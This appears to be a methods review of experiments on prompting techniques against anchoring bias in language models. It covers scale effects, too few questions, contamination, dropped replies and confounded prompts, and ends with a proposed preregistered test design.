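A high selectivity score doesn't show that a model is accurate, since Jhang's "reliable" numbers were always wrong. An experiment can test whether a technique preserves good use of evidence only if its sources are sometimes right and the prompt gives enough information to tell how often.

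A test can also reward anchoring. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) examines tests that ask a model to find the errors in a passage and score it on how many it reports. If the prompt mentions the target number of errors, a model can improve its score by repeating that number without finding any. A technique that stopped the model from copying the number would lower its score.

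### Fewer copied numbers, larger errors

In the preregistered test where smaller response scales increased errors, Jhang also measured how often models repeated numbers from the prompt. Four models solved the problems on each scale. The prompts gave the relevant figures as percentages or as frequencies, such as a number of people out of a larger group. Unlike irrelevant anchors, these figures were evidence the models needed.

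| Prompt and scale | Answers matching a number in the prompt | Change in average error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Percentages, 0 to 100 | 31.3% | |
| Percentages, 0 to 13 | 0.8% | +6.8 points |
| Percentages, 0 to 15 | 1.6% | +6.8 points |
| Frequencies, 0 to 100 | 5.5% | |
| Frequencies, 0 to 13 | 0% | +8.2 points |
| Frequencies, 0 to 15 | 0% | +11.5 points |

With the smaller scales, copying almost disappeared, and the answers got worse. Part of the drop in copying came from the test's design. The smallest number in the frequency prompts was 22, so an answer on a scale ending at 13 or 15 could not match any of their numbers. When Jhang instead converted every answer to a percentage and counted those close to a number in the prompt, the smaller scales made no detectable difference.

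An earlier exploratory run had favored the 0-to-13 scale. Qwen3-8B's error on similar problems was about 33 points on the 0-to-100 scale and 21 on the 0-to-13 scale. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the later test was preregistered and averaged four models, including Qwen3-8B. But anyone relying on the exploratory run alone would have recommended a scale that makes answers worse on average.

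### Too few questions

In a 2025 open peer review, O'Sullivan criticised Lou and Sun's study for relying on one set of questions and a few models. Lou and Sun tested the techniques on only 12 of the 62 questions. Chain-of-thought prompting reduced GPT-4's shift on eight of those 12. If the prompt had no effect and each question was equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 39% of the time. At least 10 of the 12 questions would have to move the same way for that probability to fall below 5%.

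Running each question more often gives a more precise estimate of a technique's effect on that question, but it doesn't show how the technique would do on other questions. If the effect on the index varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.3, detecting an average reduction of 0.1 with 80% probability would take about 71 questions. This weakens Lou and Sun's finding that no prompt worked, since their test could have missed a modest benefit. It weakens Kraishan's result on restating numbers even more, since that test used only five scenarios.

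### Questions the models may have seen

Testing models on published questions causes two problems. A model may have learned the true value in training, in which case the anchor would have no effect. Its training data may also describe the experiment itself. Many accounts of anchoring include the wheel-of-fortune question, so a model could reproduce or avoid the original result from memory.

Valencia-Clavijo guarded against this by adding new questions, new pairs of anchors, and a positive control, a condition where an effect should appear if the measurement works. Familiarity seems to matter, since the anchoring index in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* doubled when the researchers moved the questions to a new domain.

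Newer models may appear to resist anchors partly because they saw the test questions in training. Jhang took 30 of the 50 main questions from SynAnchors, which has been public since 2025, and wrote the other 20. Comparing the two groups would show whether the low indices of models such as GPT-6.1 Sol extend to questions they could not have seen. The problem matters less for the 2024 models in Huang and colleagues' study, which were released before SynAnchors.

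### Replies that drop out

A single missing reply can change a conclusion. Jhang tested whether asking Gemini 3.8 Flash, at low effort, for several estimates changed its hindsight bias. With 89 of the 90 items complete, the change was 1.64 percentage points and statistically significant (p = 0.011). When Jhang filled in the missing reply with the least favourable possible value, the change fell to 1.14 points and was no longer significant (p = 0.17).

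This check works for probabilities because they lie between 0 and 100. An estimate of the number of trees in the Amazon has no upper limit, so Jhang's anchoring analysis leaves out incomplete questions. The share of anchored questions can still be checked by assuming that every question a technique dropped was anchored. Under Anti-DP, 11 of Llama's 58 two-step questions were anchored. Counting the two dropped questions as anchored makes it 13 of 60, or 22%, which is still far below the original 38%. The apparent improvement in Llama's one-step answers after fine-tuning does not hold up under the same assumption.

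Techniques that ask the model to write more are likely to lose more replies. When Jhang asked gpt-oss-120b to set out its reasoning in a fixed form, four of 70 replies ended partway through a calculation.

A usable reply may also fail to follow the instructions. When Jhang asked Nemotron 3.5 Super, a model from Nvidia, for five weighted estimates, it gave only a single line in 55 of 70 replies. The scores for those replies are weak evidence about whether giving several estimates helps. Asking for one best estimate before the other five reduced the failures to 5 of 70.

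### Prompts that change two things

Several experiments do not isolate the effect of the number. In Simon Malberg and colleagues' *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), the control prompt only asks for an estimate, while the anchored prompt tells the model to compare the quantity with a given value before asking for the estimate. This comparison might change the answer whatever the value is. If Kraishan kept this format when reusing the benchmark, the resulting anchoring scores include the effect of the comparison, and a technique that completely removed the number's influence might still not bring them to zero. Using a high number in one prompt and a low number in the other, with the same comparison instruction, would solve this.

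Kapetanovic and colleagues compared a plain grading prompt with one that only described the text as a revision and one with a full note that included a prior score. The full note clearly lowered grades in seven of eight grading models, by as much as 0.706 points out of 5 in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and generally lowered them more than the revision wording did. But the full note and the revision wording differ in more than the score, so the researchers do not attribute the extra drop to the number. The same caution applies to their finding that step-by-step analysis enlarged the drop.

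Lou and Sun's "ignore" prompt, which also asked for general principles, has the same flaw on the technique's side.

### Models that newer ones have replaced

The largest set of prompt tests used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the only tests of Anti-DP used two small models from 2024. Their results may not apply well to models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose answers barely changed after they saw Jhang's random numbers. Such models may not need a prompt that tells them to ignore a number, and the prompt may do harm if it makes them ignore a good source.

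Results can also go out of date because providers may change a model without changing its name. Vaccaro recommends recording the exact version and the date of access.

### What a fair test would include

Jhang's anchoring experiment, which uses five versions of each question, is a good starting point for testing a technique. The test would run each version with the ordinary prompt, with the technique, and with a neutral instruction of about the same length. The neutral instruction would show whether any extra request to think works as well as the technique. Gutiérrez-Mandingorra and colleagues' test of warnings could not show this.

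The test would also need to:

1. Use at least 70 or so questions, written for the test, and leave out those the model answers correctly without an anchor.
2. Give the source of the informative numbers a record, such as the errors in its last ten forecasts, so that the best weight on its numbers is roughly known.
3. Measure error against the true value as well as the index, including in the version with no added number, because a technique may make ordinary answers worse.
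4. Compare the prompts question by question, and count every missing reply and every reply that did not follow the technique.
5. Test several current models, with reasoning on and off where the model allows it.

A technique would pass if it lowered the index for random numbers by a worthwhile amount without increasing the error when the source was informative. Jhang's minimum of 0.10 would be a sensible threshold. With 70 questions, five versions, three prompts and 20 runs of each combination, the test would take 21,000 calls per model, or about $210 at a cent a call.

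Vaccaro would have researchers register all of this in advance, including the exact prompts, the rules for unusable replies and a history of pilot tests. Since any one set-up is somewhat arbitrary, they could register several wordings and anchor distances and commit to reporting every result. John Horton and colleagues have argued that registration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy for researchers to quietly repeat an experiment until something works. Researchers could still explore first and register only the version that succeeded, but they would have to lie about it if a pilot history were required.

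In the main study, Jhang registered 45 tests on anchoring and four other biases, and 11 showed an effect that survived the checks for missing replies. Only one effect was clearly larger than the smallest Jhang had considered worth caring about. In that test, asking gpt-oss-120b for several estimates made its answers worse.
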